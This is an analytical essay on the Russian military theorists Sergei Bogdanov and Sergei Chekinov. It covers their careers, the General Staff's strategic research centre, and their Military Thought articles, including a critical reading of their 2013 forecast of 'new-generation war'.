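# Sergei Bogdanov and Sergei Chekinov, Theorists of the Russian General Staff

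## The two officers and the General Staff's research centre

Sergei Bogdanov and Sergei Chekinov are Russian military theorists. Between 2010 and 2017 they wrote a series of joint articles on future war for *Military Thought* (*Voyennaya Mysl'*), the Russian Defence Ministry's main journal of military theory. Their 2013 forecast of what they called "new-generation war" became one of the Russian military texts that Western analysts discuss most. Bogdanov was a general and, by every indication, a former head of the Russian General Staff's research institute, the Center for Military-Strategic Studies (TsVSI in its Russian initials, or the Center). Chekinov was a colonel. Little else about either man is public, so much of any account of their lives must be inferred from bylines and job titles.

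Bogdanov was the senior of the two by rank, although Western writers usually cite the pair as "Chekinov and Bogdanov". The byline of *The Nature and Content of a New-Generation War* (2013) lists Chekinov first, as a colonel in the reserve and Doctor of Technical Sciences, and Bogdanov second, as a retired lieutenant general and Doctor of Military Sciences. Timothy Thomas, an American specialist in Russian military writing, gives the same ranks in *The Chekinov-Bogdanov Commentaries of 2010-2017* (2020), a survey he wrote of their joint work for the US military's European Command. The names are not in alphabetical order in Russian or English. Chekinov may be listed first because he did most of the writing, but the order may have little significance.

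### Ranks, degrees and military science

A Russian lieutenant general ranks one step above major general, the lowest general's rank, and below colonel general and army general. Russia has no brigadier generals, so a lieutenant general corresponds roughly to an American major general. Colonel is the rank just below major general. An officer who leaves the Russian forces normally passes into the reserve, from which the state can still call him up, and moves to the retired list once he passes an age limit or becomes medically unfit. The age limit is higher for generals than for colonels, so if age was the reason for Bogdanov's retired status in 2013, he was older than Chekinov, probably by several years.

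Bogdanov held a Doctor of Sciences degree in military sciences, which Russia treats as a branch of learning alongside history or physics. Chekinov's doctorate is in technical sciences, meaning engineering, though the byline doesn't give his speciality. The Doctor of Sciences is the higher of Russia's two research degrees. It is often earned mid-career and requires a second, more substantial dissertation after the Candidate of Sciences, which is roughly equivalent to a Western PhD.

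Russia treats the study of war as a science with its own state institutions. Few Western countries do, so a doctorate in military sciences will look odd to most Western readers. *Vision Impossible* (Eklund, 2015), a study of recent Russian debates about the field, describes a formal division between civilian and military research. The Russian Academy of Sciences guides civilian research and keeps some autonomy, since the state controls it mostly through budgets. A Military Scientific Committee directly under the chief of the General Staff oversees military research, and Russians rarely or never question that arrangement in public.

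Russian military scientists study what war is, how to prepare for it and how to fight it, and many still expect to find laws. V. K. Kopytko and A. V. Kopylov, two regular contributors quoted by Eklund, insisted as late as 2013 that military science needs "those laws prescribed by materialist dialectics", an idea from Soviet Marxism. Forecasting is also central to the field. In the doctoral thesis *Transformation of the Russian Military*, Boli (1994) argued that Tsarist, Soviet and post-Soviet military thought all rest on military science and the concept of future war. According to Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Russian Military Science Promotes Innovation in Future Warfare*, the Russian leadership wants research on future war so that it can prepare for likely conflicts and invest in the forces they will require. Two retired officers writing forecasts were therefore doing ordinary work for their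 profession.

While Bogdanov and Chekinov were writing, Russian officers openly disagreed about what military science should cover. Eklund found more than 20 articles on its role published in *Military Thought* after 2008. Some officers held that armed struggle is its core. Colonel N. M. Vasilyev replied in 2013 that no meaningful boundary separates combat from other forms of struggle in modern war, and that it is far from clear when acts of war begin or end. Major General I. N. Vorobyev and Colonel V. A. Kiselyev, another general and colonel with doctorates, complained that their colleagues relied too heavily on the history of past wars. Lieutenant Colonel S. V. Fomov defended the field's old rationalist foundations and was proud that it had kept out postmodern theory. A Russian theorist who counts economic pressure or propaganda as part of war is taking a side in this dispute, though outsiders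 can easily miss this.

The quarrel ran in *Military Thought*. The journal descends from one that the new Soviet government started in 1918 and has had its present name since 1937. General readers could subscribe only from 1989, but Western intelligence services had prized it long before that. In the early 1960s Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer spying for the West, passed many issues to the CIA. The journal has sometimes carried official texts. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Chief of Russia's General Staff Academy Speaks Out* (1993) records that a draft of Russia's new military doctrine appeared there in May 1992. Eklund describes it as the Defence Ministry's main public journal, and an English edition is published in the United States. Its print run in 2018 was only 1,580 copies, so its readers are mostly professionals. An article in the journal is not a statement of policy, however,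 and the editors printed both Vasilyev and the colleagues he was contradicting.

### The Center

The General Staff plans Russia's military operations and directs them in wartime. Waller and Gorenburg (2024), in *The Central Brain of the Russian Armed Forces*, compare its functions to those of the US Joint Staff and the Office of the Secretary of Defense combined. The Center is the General Staff's research arm for strategy. Outsiders knew little about it until Main (2000), a British defence researcher, pieced its history together from the Russian military press in *The "Brain" of the Russian Army*. Main could not find the decree that created the Center.

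The Soviet General Staff opened the Center on 26 January 1985 as the Center for Operational-Strategic Research. Main's Russian sources credit Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, then chief of the General Staff, and his deputy Makhmut Gareyev with setting it up. One of those sources attributes the decision to the shrinking of the armed forces and the end of the confrontation between the two blocs, but this looks like hindsight, because in January 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev had not yet come to power and the large troop cuts were years away. The initial staff were experienced General Staff officers, many from its Operations Directorate, and leading military academics. Their assignment was to research strategy, the structure of the armed forces and operational art, the Russian term for the level of command between strategy and tactics.

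In 1991 the Center took its present name and Bogdanov became its head. The name probably changed after January, because *Desert Storm*, Villahermosa and Glantz's study of Soviet commentary on the Gulf War, uses a version of the old name for the Center when it reports a Major General Zhivits's comments from there on the war's first week. According to Main, the Center's remit widened with the new name to include preparing strategic-level decisions for the country's leaders and coordinating other institutes' research on the same questions. As far as Main could determine, the Center had three main directorates, for military security, the structure of the military and the use of the armed forces.

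In a 1997 article that Main translates, the Russian commentator Solov'yev lists ten of the Center's tasks. Some are typical of a research institute, such as assessing the world military situation or developing nuclear strategy. Others are closer to staff work. The Center drew up the military and economic case for each stage of army reform, collected the results of exercises that the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff led, and prepared the conferences at which they spoke.

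The Center also helped write Russia's military doctrine, the state's official statement of which wars it expects and how it means to fight them. The evidence for its role in the 1993 doctrine is circumstantial. A. F. Klimenko, one of the Center's department heads, published a major article in *Military Thought* in 1992 on a doctrine for the Commonwealth of Independent States, the loose association of former Soviet republics. Main inferred from this that Klimenko and the Center very likely helped draft the Russian document, but in the conclusion Main presents this as something "we know". The evidence for the 2000 doctrine is stronger, because Solov'yev reported that Russia's Defence Council had instructed the Center to develop it, although most of the public credit went to Colonel General V. Manilov.

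*Russia's Military Scientists and Future Warfare*, published by Eurasia Daily Monitor in 2019, describes the Center as a highly influential body that helps formulate doctrine and writes classified papers on strategy and future war. The Washington think tank CEPA believes that units under the General Staff, including the Center, probably developed the nuclear doctrines of 2020 and 2024. It is unclear how much of any draft survived into the final text. Main conceded that the Center's overall influence on policy could "only be guessed at", and Lieutenant General V. K. Potemkin, one of its heads, complained in 1998 about the delay between working out proposals and acting on them.

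The Center also extended its reach by teaching officers from the General Staff and the central apparatus of the Defence Ministry, who prepared and defended candidate's and doctoral dissertations there. Main names General V. Prudnikov of the air defence troops and Colonel General B. Korol'kov of the Gagarin Air Force Academy among those who earned degrees this way. Around 2000 the Center's own scholars included only 10 Doctors of Science and 30 Candidates, so Bogdanov's and Chekinov's doctorates would have put them in a small group.

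The Center's first head was Colonel General V. Korobushin, a Doctor of Military Science and Lenin Prize winner, who left in 1991. Bogdanov succeeded him and served until 1994. Potemkin took over in 1995 and Klimenko in 1999. Vladimir Ostankov, whom Eurasia Daily Monitor describes as a retired lieutenant general and former head of the Center, held the post at some later point. He is very probably the Colonel "B Ostankov" who led one of its research groups when Main was writing, since the Cyrillic letter for V looks like a Latin B.

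Waller and Gorenburg list the Center in September 2024 as part of the Military Academy of the General Staff, the college for senior officers. The two were still separate in March 2000, when Main named the academy among the institutions the Center worked with. The transfer therefore happened between those dates, but none of these accounts gives the year. The 2019 article still places the Center directly under the General Staff, but this is weak evidence that the transfer had not yet happened. The article gives the Center's full Russian name with the same misplaced soft sign as Main, so the label may have been copied from an older source. The academy also belongs to the General Staff, so "under the General Staff" would be accurate either way.

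### Bogdanov's career

Main calls the Center's second head "Lieutenant-General Professor S Bogdanov", omitting the second initial that appears in *Military Thought*. Identifying him as S. A. Bogdanov, the later co-author, is therefore an inference, but a strong one. The rank, surname, first initial and interests all match. Main's Bogdanov published on the lessons of Desert Storm, the 1991 campaign against Iraq, and S. A. Bogdanov was still treating that war as a turning point in 2013. Bogdanov is a fairly common name in Russia, but it is unlikely that two lieutenant generals shared it and worked on the same questions.

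Main found little about his background. According to one source, he graduated from the General Staff Academy, which would be normal for his rank. Russian Life's *Yuri Rodionov, soldier* reports that most of Russia's military elite passes through the academy, and that its students are experienced officers who have already made a name in the army. The first firm date in his career is May 1991, by which time he was head of the Center. He held the post through the collapse of the Soviet Union and the creation of a separate Russian army. Throughout 1991–1993 he published on Desert Storm and on the theory of military conflict and how to prevent it.

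Bogdanov was prominent enough in those years to be one of 55 speakers, along with the defence minister, Pavel Grachev, and the Russian vice-president, at a conference on the creation of the Russian Defence Ministry and armed forces. It was held at the General Staff Academy on 27–30 May 1992. *Military Thought* printed 24 of the speeches in a special supplement, including two from the Center. Bogdanov spoke on the management of military conflict, and Major General V. I. Chepurnoy called for a peacetime army of no more than 1.2 to 1.5 million men.

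A few months later Bogdanov explained Russian defence policy to foreign diplomats in Moscow. Main says only that this was less than two weeks after a newspaper round table of October 1992, so it took place in October or early November. At the round table Bogdanov's first deputy at the Center, Lieutenant General A. V. Politsyn, had called internal instability in Russia and its neighbours more dangerous than any outside threat. Bogdanov expressed the same concern to the diplomats, telling them that some 30 armed conflicts and about 70 disputes had flared up on former Soviet territory in 1991–1992. He called the internal situation the most unfavourable since the civil war that followed the 1917 revolution. The count is hard to check because the text Main quotes from a press release by the state news agency ITAR-TASS defines neither "conflict" nor "dispute".

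He then forecast that local conflicts of varying intensity might take the place of a world war over the next 10 to 15 years. Russian doctrine had accordingly moved away from preparing for an all-out nuclear attack and towards repelling a possible local aggression, and he discussed cutting the armed forces in three stages to 1.5 million men by 1995, the top of Chepurnoy's range. The forecast held up fairly well, as Russia fought two wars in Chechnya in that period and none against a major power. A Latvian diplomat asked how Russia meant to defend its citizens abroad. The question was pointed because Latvia had a large Russian-speaking population and Russian troops were still on its soil. Bogdanov answered that Russia would use "economic and political, rather than military means". He was speaking as an official reassuring foreigners, so his answer is weak evidence of his theoretical views.

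Bogdanov left the Center in 1994. By March 2000 he was running the Centre for Operational-Border Research of the Federal Border Guard Service, then an agency separate from the armed forces. Main lists him among the former colleagues who had kept up their links with the Center. It is not known when he took the border post, how long he stayed or when he retired. The next record of him is an article on the opening phase of war that he published alone in *Military Thought* in 2003, the earliest item on Thomas's list.

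### Chekinov, and the silence after 2017

There is not even an outline of this kind for Chekinov. The 2013 byline gives his rank, reserve status and doctorate, but no employer. Thomas introduces him only by rank, and the earliest of his articles on Thomas's list dates from 2010. Neither source connects him with the Center or identifies him as its head.

Main's history names four heads of the Center up to 1999, and Chekinov is not among them, so if he ever ran it, he did so later. He is also missing from Main's list of articles that the Center's members published between 1996 and early 2000. This is limited evidence, because the list consists largely of newspaper pieces on policy, and an engineer's work could easily have gone into technical or classified papers. The best lead is his Doctor of Sciences degree, which required a dissertation. Russian dissertation records normally give the candidate's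 institution, unless the work was secret. Until someone produces such a record, or an author's note that names his post, any statement that Chekinov worked at the Center or directed it needs its own source.

Their last joint article appeared in the first issue of *Military Thought* for 2017. In November 2020 Thomas reported that neither man had published since and wrote that they had "disappeared from public view" without explanation. His report covers *Military Thought*, *Army Journal* and the *Journal of the Academy of Military Science*, which he describes as the three most popular Russian military journals for army matters. Thomas was almost certainly the T. Thomas on the American team that in 1997 studied the Bosnian peacekeeping operation jointly with officers of the Center.

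Bogdanov's age or health may explain the silence. He was already a lieutenant general in 1991, so he was probably in his seventies or older by 2017. That would not explain Chekinov's silence, since he was probably younger and had published on his own before. Either man might also have kept writing for classified publications, which a survey of public journals would not cover. Thomas mentions no death or dispute. His survey stops in November 2020 and does not establish whether either man has published since or is still alive.

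## What they wrote for Military Thought and how they argued

Bogdanov was publishing almost two decades before Chekinov's first known article. On 31 January 1991, two weeks into the American-led bombing of Iraq, the army newspaper *Krasnaya Zvezda* ran a piece under the name S. Bogdanov on how the General Staff was following the war. *Oz Revisited* (Felker 1994), a US Air Force officer's thesis on Russian reactions to the war, lists that piece and describes a round table on the opening air operations that General Bogdanov chaired in May. The participants included the chiefs of staff of the air force and the air defence forces. One participant, Major General A. Gulko, argued that air power had not achieved the coalition's goals alone but had prepared the way for all its forces to win with few losses. Felker's account of the meeting does not give Bogdanov's own view.

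Many Russian officers were also studying the 1991 Gulf War. In *Desert Storm and Its Meaning*, a RAND study, Lambeth (1992) found that Russian analysts had publicly concluded that modern war had changed radically within a few years, and that air power had become the decisive element in winning with few losses. Both conclusions recur in Bogdanov's later work with Chekinov.

Between 1991 and 1993 Bogdanov also published the articles on Desert Storm and on preventing military conflict that Main mentions. In May 1992 he gave a conference speech on the related subject of managing military conflict. *Military Thought* probably printed the speech in the special edition of July 1992, which Felker cites for a piece by Igor Rodionov, the head of the General Staff Academy. Main gives the speech's subject but does not describe its argument.

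The later record comes from Thomas, who lists these articles in *Military Thought*:

| Title in English | Authors | Issue |
|---|---|---|
| Features of the Initial Period of War: Past and Future | Bogdanov | 2003, No. 5 |
| On the Character of Armed Conflict in the 21st Century | Gorbunov and Bogdanov | 2009, No. 3 |
| Asymmetric Actions in Support of the Military Security of Russia | Chekinov and Bogdanov | 2010, No. 3 |
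| Forecasting Trends in Military Art at the Beginning of the 21st Century | Chekinov | 2010, No. 7 |
| The Influence of Indirect Actions on the Character of Modern War | Chekinov and Bogdanov | 2011, No. 6 |
| Strategic Deterrence and the National Security of Russia in Contemporary Times | Chekinov and Bogdanov | 2012, No. 3 |
| Modern Views on the System of Knowledge in Military Science | Chekinov and Bogdanov | 2012, No. 8 |
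| The Initial Period of War and Its Impact on Preparing the Country for a Future War | Chekinov and Bogdanov | 2012, No. 11 |
| The Nature and Content of a New-Generation War | Chekinov and Bogdanov | 2013, No. 10 |
| Military Futurology: Its Origin, Development and Role, and Its Place in the System of Military Science | Chekinov and Bogdanov | 2014, No. 8 |
| Military Art in the Early Part of the 21st Century: Problems and Opinions | Chekinov and Bogdanov | 2015, No. 1 |
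| Forecasting the Character and Content of Future War: Problems and Opinions | Chekinov and Bogdanov | 2015, No. 10 |
| The Development of Contemporary Military Art from the Perspective of Military Systematology | Chekinov and Bogdanov | 2015, No. 11 |
| Features of Ensuring Russia's Military Security in the 21st Century under Globalization | Chekinov and Bogdanov | 2016, No. 6 |
| Military Strategy: A Look to the Future | Chekinov and Bogdanov | 2016, No. 11 |
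| The Essence and Content of Understanding War in the 21st Century | Chekinov and Bogdanov | 2017, No. 1 |

Thomas lists thirteen joint articles in his appendix and gives the same number in his introduction, although the appendix heading has twelve. English titles vary between translations, so one article can appear in Western footnotes under two titles. Issue numbers can also differ between the Russian and English editions. The 2013 article was in No. 10 of the Russian edition and No. 4 of the English one.

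By January 2017 Bogdanov had been publishing for 26 years. No known article of his dates from between 1993 and 2003, though neither Main nor Thomas tried to list everything he wrote. Chekinov's known articles all appeared within seven years, starting with the first he wrote with Bogdanov. The phrase "decades of writing" is therefore accurate for Bogdanov, but nothing found so far supports it for Chekinov.

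### Asymmetric actions

Their first joint article, *The asymmetric answers (with the focus on Russia's rhetoric and actions)* (2009), took up an existing political slogan. They found "asymmetric answers" in the rhetoric of Soviet leaders and again in the Russian president's from the early 2000s. An asymmetric answer is meant to let the weaker side cancel out an imbalance of power as cheaply as it can. They quoted Vladimir Putin's promise that Russia's responses would be asymmetrical, less costly and based on intellectual superiority.

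They then tried to turn it into a military concept, defining an asymmetric approach as a combination of forms and methods of using forces that depends on the adversaries' unequal strengths and lets a state avoid a direct armed clash or soften its consequences. Russia might, for example, make an opponent worry about Russian intentions, demonstrate the readiness of its forces in a strategic area, or deter an attack by implying that it would certainly destroy the opponent's vulnerable targets.

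The targets they listed at the end of the article included the government and military command, heavy industry and energy, the transport network, and sites that are dangerous when damaged, such as dams, chemical plants and nuclear power stations. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, to which Russia is a party, forbids most attacks on dams and nuclear power stations that could release dangerous forces and cause severe civilian losses. The list seems inconsistent with a definition that is about avoiding a clash. It makes sense as a threat, but they also wrote that Russia would combine direct military operations with asymmetric actions that inflict unacceptable damage in nonmilitary areas. Thomas took this as a serious statement about the targets of future war, and the text can be read that way.

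### Indirect actions and the weather weapons

Thomas found that many paragraphs in the 2011 article on indirect actions had appeared word for word in the 2010 article, and he judged that the later article offered Western analysts little new on familiar topics. In January 2015 Bogdanov and Chekinov repeated, almost unchanged, their 2011 claim that information could now accomplish strategic tasks such as disorganising an opponent's government, shaping public opinion and organising antigovernment demonstrations. An idea that appears in several of their articles may therefore be a copied passage, so its repetition is weak evidence that they had re-examined it.

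In 2011 they mainly argued that information technology could serve the same ends as military intervention or economic expansion. They warned that states that failed to protect themselves risked losing their political sovereignty and economic independence. They cited the "colour revolutions", the popular uprisings that overthrew governments in Georgia, Ukraine and elsewhere, as an example of psychological manipulation that American military and intelligence services had worked on. They also claimed there were "dozens if not hundreds" of manipulation methods. The best of these supposedly achieved "metaprogramming", installing filters in people or institutions so that they saw the world as the programmers wished. The passage that Thomas quotes offers no evidence that propaganda or persuasion can achieve such complete control.

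They also discussed HAARP, the High Frequency Active Auroral Research Program. According to Thomas, they wrote that its radio emissions could penetrate the ground and the sea, locate bunkers, and disable ballistic missiles and submarine control systems. The article also covered the belief that HAARP can manipulate the weather, cause earthquakes and tsunamis, or create magnetic storms that affect navigation systems and people's minds.

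HAARP is a field of antennas in Alaska that the US armed forces built to study the ionosphere, the electrically charged upper part of the atmosphere. The University of Alaska took it over in 2015. Part of the claim has some basis. Researchers at HAARP have generated very low-frequency waves by heating the ionosphere in pulses. Such waves pass through seawater and rock, and the military hoped to use them to communicate with submarines and detect underground structures. But the waves they produced are far too weak to disable a missile.

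The claims about weather and earthquakes are not physically plausible. HAARP transmits at roughly 3 to 10 megahertz. Waves in that band lose almost no energy to the lower atmosphere, where weather forms. They fade within about a metre of seawater and reach at most a few hundred metres into even dry rock, while most earthquakes start kilometres down. At its full power of 3.6 megawatts, the transmitter would have to run for more than 17 years to emit as much energy as a single magnitude 7 earthquake radiates in seismic waves.

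Weather warfare has a modest history. The United States seeded clouds over Indochina from 1967 to 1972 to lengthen the rainy season along enemy supply routes, and a 1977 convention, which the Soviet Union joined, prohibits hostile uses of such techniques. Cloud seeding can at best draw somewhat more rain from existing clouds. In October 2015 Bogdanov and Chekinov nevertheless forecast, as their own view, that future wars would involve unconventional weapons that cause earthquakes, typhoons and sustained downpours. Thomas noticed almost the same wording in their 2013 article. He repeated the claims without questioning them, and his conclusions include attempts to change the climate among the possible opening moves of a war.

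In 2013 they also listed infrasound and "psychotronic effects" among the means of wearing down enemy troops and civilians. Infrasound, which is too low-pitched to hear, can cause discomfort at very high intensity, but nobody has demonstrated a practical weapon based on it. "Psychotronic" refers to devices that supposedly act on the mind from a distance, and no reproducible experiment has shown that they work. They included these claims alongside sober discussion of cruise missiles and electronic warfare, without noting that the evidence for infrasound and psychotronic weapons is much weaker.

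### Deterrence and the opening of a war

The first of their 2012 articles is sounder. It defines deterrence as a state's coordinated political, diplomatic, economic, military, nonmilitary and other measures to convince a potential aggressor that military action would be futile, because the retaliation could be unacceptable to him. Western theorists usually separate deterrence by denial, in which the attack looks unlikely to succeed, from deterrence by punishment, in which the attacker would suffer too much harm even if it succeeded. The article's definition combines the two, because "futile" suggests denial but the reason given, retaliation, is punishment.

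The Russian military's usual word for deterrence is *sderzhivanie*, which Thomas explains as containing an opponent, while the rarer *ustrashenie* means frightening him. Containment can continue after fighting starts. In peacetime, the two men wrote, strategic deterrence discourages aggression or pressure on Russia, often through a show of force. In wartime it is meant to stop an enemy from resorting to nuclear, chemical or biological weapons and to keep the fighting from growing or intensifying. They distinguished global deterrence, which threatens massive use of strategic nuclear and conventional weapons, from regional deterrence, which relies on conventional weapons and in some cases on shorter-range nuclear ones.

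Bogdanov and Chekinov's concepts of asymmetric action and strategic deterrence overlap a good deal. In 2010 they treated deterrence as one kind of asymmetric action, but by 2012 they included the ability and resolve to carry out asymmetric and indirect operations in strategic deterrence. It is hard to say what either concept would exclude.

In the November 2012 article they returned to the initial period of war, an old subject in Russian military thought and the topic of Bogdanov's solo article of 2003. *An Assessment of the Initial Period of War* (2022) reports that Soviet scholars blamed their country's failures at the start of the Second World War on an expectation that preparations would resemble those of the First. In later Soviet doctrine, as Felker describes it, the initial period was when states mobilised and deployed their main forces, with only limited fighting until they were ready.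 The Gulf War unsettled this view because the opening air campaign seemed to have decided the outcome. Felker quotes a General Staff officer: "Hussein did not preempt and so he lost!"

In 2012 they took their definition of the initial period of war from military history. It is the time when warring states use forces deployed before the war to achieve their immediate strategic objectives, or to create favourable conditions for committing the main forces and continuing operations. They then included subversion, provocations, bribery and psychological attacks in this period, and expected it to be decisive. This makes it unclear when the period starts, because the definition has it start with military operations, but a campaign of bribery could begin long before the fighting.

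They also argued that a country expecting an attack should publicize its preparations, even as the aggressor conceals its own. It should broadcast news that the economy and public are getting ready for war, call up reservists of many ages, move units on high alert and warn the population about the enemy's intentions. It should also stage false activity for enemy reconnaissance to find. Thomas describes this as a campaign to prepare Russia's own population, though much of it would clearly also be meant for the enemy.

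### Futurology, military art and strategy

The 2014 article on military futurology made forecasting its main subject. Thomas lists the article without summarizing it, but the title suggests that the two men traced the field's origin and development and argued for its place within military science. Chekinov had written alone on forecasting trends in military art in 2010, so this is one of the few themes he may have worked on before the two wrote about it together.

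In a January 2015 article, they defined military art as the theory and practice of preparing and conducting armed struggle on land, at sea or in space. Their boldest prediction was that striking an adversary from a distance, using advanced information technology, would become the main way to achieve objectives. They expected this to erase the differences between the strategic, operational and tactical levels of war, and between offence and defence. The argument has some force, since one long-range missile can support a local battle or hit a national command post. But states would still have to decide what a war is for and coordinate campaigns, which are the tasks the levels describe. The same article also stressed older skills, above all ruse, cunning and surprise.

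The long article on military strategy of November 2016 is the most scholastic of the group. Thomas found it hard to follow in places and counted 14 headings, including strategy's nature, content, regularities, principles and tasks. In their scheme, regularities are broad developments, such as improvements in weapons, from which theorists derive principles to guide leaders' decisions. The peacetime principles include strategic deterrence and the timely build-up of reserves. The principles for fighting include surprise, asymmetric actions and preventive action. They accepted that principles change, but 25 years after the Soviet Union ended they still listed "general laws of war and materialist dialectics" among the things that determine strategy's tasks.

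The article is more useful on nonmilitary measures, which in peacetime are meant to win allies, neutralise threats and strengthen strategic stability. In wartime they are meant to intimidate the adversary, undermine its economy and destabilise its society. The two men also explained that conclusions about strategy like theirs are proposals until the country's top political and military leaders approve them as doctrine, which has the force of law.

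### How they built a forecast

Chekinov and Bogdanov usually began with their colleagues' work. The abstract of their 2013 article describes it as an analysis of Defence Ministry publications and other sources on the country's security, and the article opens with the views that Russian military experts had published that year. They then turned to recent wars, picked out what seemed new and assumed that it would grow. In the article on the initial period of war, for example, they inferred from the way American and allied forces had fought in recent decades that a new-generation war would take place mostly in its opening phase, on a large scale and at high speed.

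This is a reasonable way to produce hypotheses, but in most of the wars in the sample, the United States and its allies fought much weaker states. Felker quotes Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev as saying in 1991 that air operations as long as those against Iraq would have been impossible against an enemy of roughly equal strength. A forecast for a war between Russia and NATO, or any opponent with strong air defences, needs an argument for why the pattern would still hold, and the passages Thomas quotes do not contain one.

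Russian forecasters already had reason not to assume that the next war would resemble the one they had studied. V. Tsygichko, who headed a Moscow centre for security studies, admitted in March 1991 that the General Staff's models had failed to predict the outcome of the Gulf War and had greatly overestimated the coalition's losses. He blamed a lack of reliable figures for allied weapons and the models' failure to account for poor Iraqi morale and discipline. Felker adds that the models were built on earlier Soviet ideas of future war. A forecaster who relied on Desert Storm instead could make the same mistake.

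The joint forecasts are also hard to score. The two men wrote that developments were "very probable" or would "most likely" happen, but in the passages that Thomas reproduces they gave no numerical probabilities and almost no dates. A rare exception is an October 2015 estimate that the opening period of a war would last about a month. They also did not say what result would prove them wrong. Bogdanov had been more precise in 1992, when he told foreign diplomats that his forecast about local conflicts covered the next 10 to 15 years.

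## The 2013 forecast of new-generation war and its later revision

Chekinov and Bogdanov based their 2013 forecast on the Gulf War of 1991, which they called the first war of a high-technology age. By their account, the Americans opened it with an "electronic knockdown", a round-the-clock electronic attack that accompanied the first air and missile strikes and left Iraq's air force and air defences unable to respond. The strikes lasted for weeks, and an Iraqi army of half a million then collapsed almost without a fight. Commanders used satellites widely for the first time, down to battalion level, and a single system linked reconnaissance, jamming and long-range fire. Chekinov and Bogdanov concluded that the Gulf War had ended an older kind of war, in which armies of millions fought along continuous front lines and the side with greater numbers won.

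Bogdanov and Chekinov said little about the coalition's ground army, which included several hundred thousand Americans. Iraq announced its withdrawal from Kuwait only after that army attacked. NATO's 1999 campaign against Yugoslavia would have been a better example of a war won from the air, but they cited it only as a case of information superiority. The Dutch scholar Osinga observes that visions of future war often reflect recent and sometimes traumatic experience. The Gulf War was 22 years old by 2013, but Bogdanov had written about it at the time, and it probably shaped his ideas more than later wars did.

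Chekinov and Bogdanov had already used the term "new-generation war" in their November 2012 article, and in 2013 they attributed it to the many Russian experts then writing about future war. They gave most prominence to Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the General Staff, and quoted at length from an article he had published that February.

Chekinov and Bogdanov also drew on earlier work by Vladimir Slipchenko, a major general who divided the history of war into six generations by their main weapons. The fifth generation was nuclear war, and the sixth would be fought with precise conventional weapons fired from a distance. They cited Slipchenko's 1999 book for the idea that such a war mainly aims to destroy the enemy's economy, and for the claim that "keeping the man outside of the battlespace" is what makes it new. Thomas (2019), in *Russian Forecasts of Future War*, summarises an article published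 after Slipchenko's death. In it, Slipchenko expected systems that combine reconnaissance and strikes to clash with defensive systems, in place of masses of troops. Organisation, command and communications would then matter more than numbers.

Thomas judged that many of the points in the 2013 article follow Slipchenko, which seems right, but Chekinov and Bogdanov were less willing to do without an army. They listed overrunning the enemy's territory among the main objectives of a new-generation war. They thought it "very probable" that an attacker would achieve his political and military goals before deploying ground forces, yet in the next paragraph they wrote that nobody could attain the war's end goals without those forces. The two statements are compatible if missiles break the enemy's resistance and troops then occupy the country, but Chekinov and Bogdanov didn't explain them that way.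 Other Russian theorists saw a choice between the two positions. V. A. Kiselev, a professor at Russia's Combined Arms Academy, wrote in 2017 of two lines of thinking, one about wars that aerospace weapons win alone and the other about wars for territory, which still need ground troops.

### The predicted sequence

In the forecast, the attack begins months before any shooting. Working to a joint plan, the aggressor states apply informational, psychological, diplomatic and economic pressure. They persuade the world that they must overthrow a tyranny, and they try to turn the target country's people and soldiers against their own government. They do this through the mass media, religious and cultural institutions, foreign-funded movements and scholars with foreign grants. As an example, Chekinov and Bogdanov described a programme at MacDill Air Force Base in Florida, in which 50 operators each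 ran up to ten false identities on social networks, in languages such as Arabic and Urdu. They put its cost at $2.76 million. The British press had reported a contract of that size in 2011, but the sum is very small for a programme they presented as helping to bring down states.

Meanwhile the attacker hides the date and scale of the coming operation by leaking false orders and having senior officials make misleading statements. He bribes or blackmails officials and commanders into neglecting their duties. His agents give money and weapons to discontented groups and encourage panic and disobedience. Chekinov and Bogdanov also thought he might use genetically engineered biological weapons that alter people's moods and will, though nobody has shown that such a weapon exists.

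Chekinov and Bogdanov then listed no-fly zones, blockades and private military companies working with an armed opposition. The list closely follows Gerasimov's description of the 2011 intervention in Libya, as translated into English by Robert Coalson on HuffPost, but they gave no footnote there. They called these measures "nonmilitary", which is an odd word for a no-fly zone, since a state has to be ready to shoot down aircraft to enforce one.

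Just before the military phase, the attacker uses special forces, satellites and spies to locate the most important targets, and loads digital maps into its missiles' guidance systems. The electronic attack starts hours before the first missiles and may last up to two days, so it overlaps with the air offensive. An aerospace operation lasting several days follows. In the first hours, the attacker tries to disorganise the defender's air force and air defences to prevent retaliation. During the first day it also strikes political and military leaders, command centres, communications, key industry, and power and water supplies, hoping to make the country sue for peace. According to Chekinov and Bogdanov, American planners believed that an enemy that lost up to half of its control system would stop resisting.

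Chekinov and Bogdanov divided the war into an opening and a closing period. The opening period decides the war, and includes the information operation, the electronic attack, the aerospace operation and continued long-range strikes throughout the defender's country. It is meant to keep the defender from deploying his forces in good order or switching the economy to war production. In the closing period, reconnaissance units find the surviving enemy units and send their coordinates to missile and artillery crews. Airborne troops surround the remaining points of resistance, and ground troops clear them.

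Most of the 2013 forecast describes what an aggressor would do to a victim, and Chekinov and Bogdanov urged Russia to prepare for such wars without delay. Western analysts disagree about whether the two men were also describing how Russia meant to fight.

### Robots

The passage on robots is short. While the aerospace operation is under way, the defender must expect an attack by "walking, crawling, leaping, and flying robots" and by robot-controlled systems that can fight independently, alongside unpiloted aircraft. The grammar leaves it unclear whether all of the robots can fight independently or only some of them. Their tasks include:

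- reconnaissance and collecting data
- coordinating the operations of different units and arms of the service
- repairing equipment and building defences
- destroying enemy hardware
- clearing mines and decontaminating ground

In dangerous areas, groups of robots would replace ground troops and naval forces, both on the surface and in the deep sea, and would conduct operations on their own.

Chekinov and Bogdanov footnoted this passage to Gerasimov's February article. In the HuffPost translation, Gerasimov expects tomorrow's battlefields to be full of robots that walk, crawl, jump and fly, and considers it "possible" that a fully robotised unit will exist in the near future. He then asks how to fight a robotised enemy and what robots Russia needs. Chekinov and Bogdanov turned his forecast into an unqualified prediction and added a list of tasks, but did not address his questions.

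Chekinov and Bogdanov also did not discuss who would control the robots, how a robot would tell a soldier from a civilian, or what would happen when it made a mistake. They did not ask how robots would work under jamming, although the war they forecast opens with up to two days of electronic attack. The attacker's own jamming could cut off its remotely controlled robots from their operators. Robots that fight independently would avoid this problem but make the questions about control and error harder.

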